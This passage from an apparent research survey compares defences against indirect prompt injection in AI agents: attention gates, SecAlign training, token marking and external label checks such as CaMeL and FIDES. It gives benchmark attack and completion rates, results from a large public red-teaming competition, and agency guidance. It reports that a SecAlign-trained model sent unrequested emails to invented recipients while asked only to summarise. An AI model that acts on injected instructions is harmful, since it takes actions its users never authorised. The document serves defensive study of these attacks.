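| AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | Tasks completed | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | Successful attacks | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
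| LLMail-Inject | Successful attacks | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

The gates had the lowest attack rate on every benchmark, but on AgentDyn they also cut the number of tasks the model completed by almost half. AgentDyn's tasks depend on helpful instructions in outside data, and the gates reduce attention to helpful and harmful instructions alike. This is probably the main reason for the drop, though SecAlign also trains models to ignore instructions in data, and its completion rate rose.

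The tradeoff between completing tasks and blocking attacks varies between models. One gated version of GPT-OSS-20B completed 50.2% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack and allowed 8.9% of the attacks. Another, trained with a different learning rate, completed 45.9% and allowed 3.9%. A developer can choose between such versions, but the choice depends on the benchmark's tasks.

SecAlign's training made the model less safe than the undefended one on the email benchmark, where SecAlign scored 12.7%. The user asked only for a summary, but the trained model called a tool in about 30% of its replies, often with an invented recipient and sometimes with details from the attacker's email.

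These rates don't transfer between studies, even for the same model. Li and colleagues reported that Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign's training completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, against 41.7% here. On InjecAgent, fixed attacks succeed 0.5% of the time in SecAlign's own test software, but Shilov and colleagues measured 5%. When Shilov and colleagues reran SecAlign's set-up on their 100 goals, between 90% and 95% of the model's replies had no valid next step. The software counted all of those as failed attacks, so the rate was low partly because the model had stopped working.

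### Thousands of attempts by people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them leading models from 2025. An attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

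Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including careless ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10% for the attention gates. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who made 139 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

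The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. These conditions favoured the attackers, but each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use.

Many attacks in the competition succeeded against Meta's SecAlign model. The organisers built a benchmark from up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario. Of its 2,679 attacks, 217 succeeded against SecAlign and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign could not run the scenarios that involve images. The competition included no model with segment vectors, rotated embeddings or attention gates, so nobody knows how well those would resist several hundred motivated people.

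Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist isn't enough, and they call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

### What developers and agencies advise

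The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published similar advice in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. David C expects that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection, because a model only predicts the next token.

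That reason applies to standard models but not to those with gates or rotated embeddings, which do process the two kinds of text differently. The conclusion still holds for these designs because neither comes with a guarantee.

David C accepts that marking data makes attacks harder, but advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the system can do. One rule in the post is that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has read a stranger's invoice could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. This works like a single label for a whole conversation and has the same drawback. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

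OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to follow the most trusted source when instructions conflict. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the order from most to least trusted is system, developer, user and tool, and the training uses reinforcement learning. Like any training, this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the ranking.

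A day later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observed that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A better boundary between instructions and data would help less against these attacks, such as the false note that a supplier has changed banks.

Anthropic proposed the public competition, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among those who broke the 12 defences. With CaMeL, Google DeepMind tried to put the boundary outside the model. This work was published as research papers and is not company policy.

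### Internal labels behind an external check

The two kinds of defence could complement each other. Shilov and colleagues note that CaMeL does nothing about injections that only distort a summary, and a gated model might resist some of those. The payment rule in FIDES lets through whatever account number the reader returns, so gates could also help there by making the reader less likely to return an attacker's number.

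Combining defences often helps less than expected, because an attacker can look for text that gets past all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several injection detectors didn't stop their attacks. An external check differs in that it compares labels and doesn't process the attacker's text, so no wording can make it allow a payment.

We found no study that measured this kind of combination. Shilov and colleagues, Kariyappa and Suh, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models without an external check, while the tests of FIDES and RANDORI used ordinary models. One could test the combination simply by running FIDES with a gated reader and then with an ordinary one, aiming adaptive attacks at the reader's answers, and counting the payments to the wrong account.

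The table compares the five approaches. The guarantees it lists hold only if the application assigns the labels correctly and the software has no faults. The losses were measured on different models and benchmarks, so they indicate what kind of loss to expect but can't be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Against whom | What it loses | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
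| Marking tokens | Nothing | Resists most fixed attacks; AIR also resisted a gradient attack with a small budget | Little in single exchanges; ASIDE lost most tool use on GPT-OSS-20B | Weights, for training |
| Biasing attention | Nothing while the penalty is finite | Resists fixed and many black-box attacks; a white-box attack beat the gates in 90% of cases | Little on most benchmarks; nearly half the completed AgentDyn tasks on Llama-3.3-70B | Weights and attention scores |
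| Cutting attention paths | Untrusted text has no effect on the protected positions | Anyone who controls only the content of that text, even with full knowledge of the weights | All use of the text at those positions | Attention scores; no training needed |
| Labels outside the model | Untrusted text can't cause the actions that the policy forbids; the exact theorem depends on the system | Anyone who controls only the untrusted text, however the model behaves | Many tasks whose next step depends on that text; users' time for approvals | None |
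| Estimating influence | Nothing from the estimate alone; a second run without the cleared inputs keeps their content out of the new answer | For the second run, anyone who controls only those inputs | Extra model calls, and sometimes a worse answer | Ranges from the agent's log to token probabilities, attention or weights |
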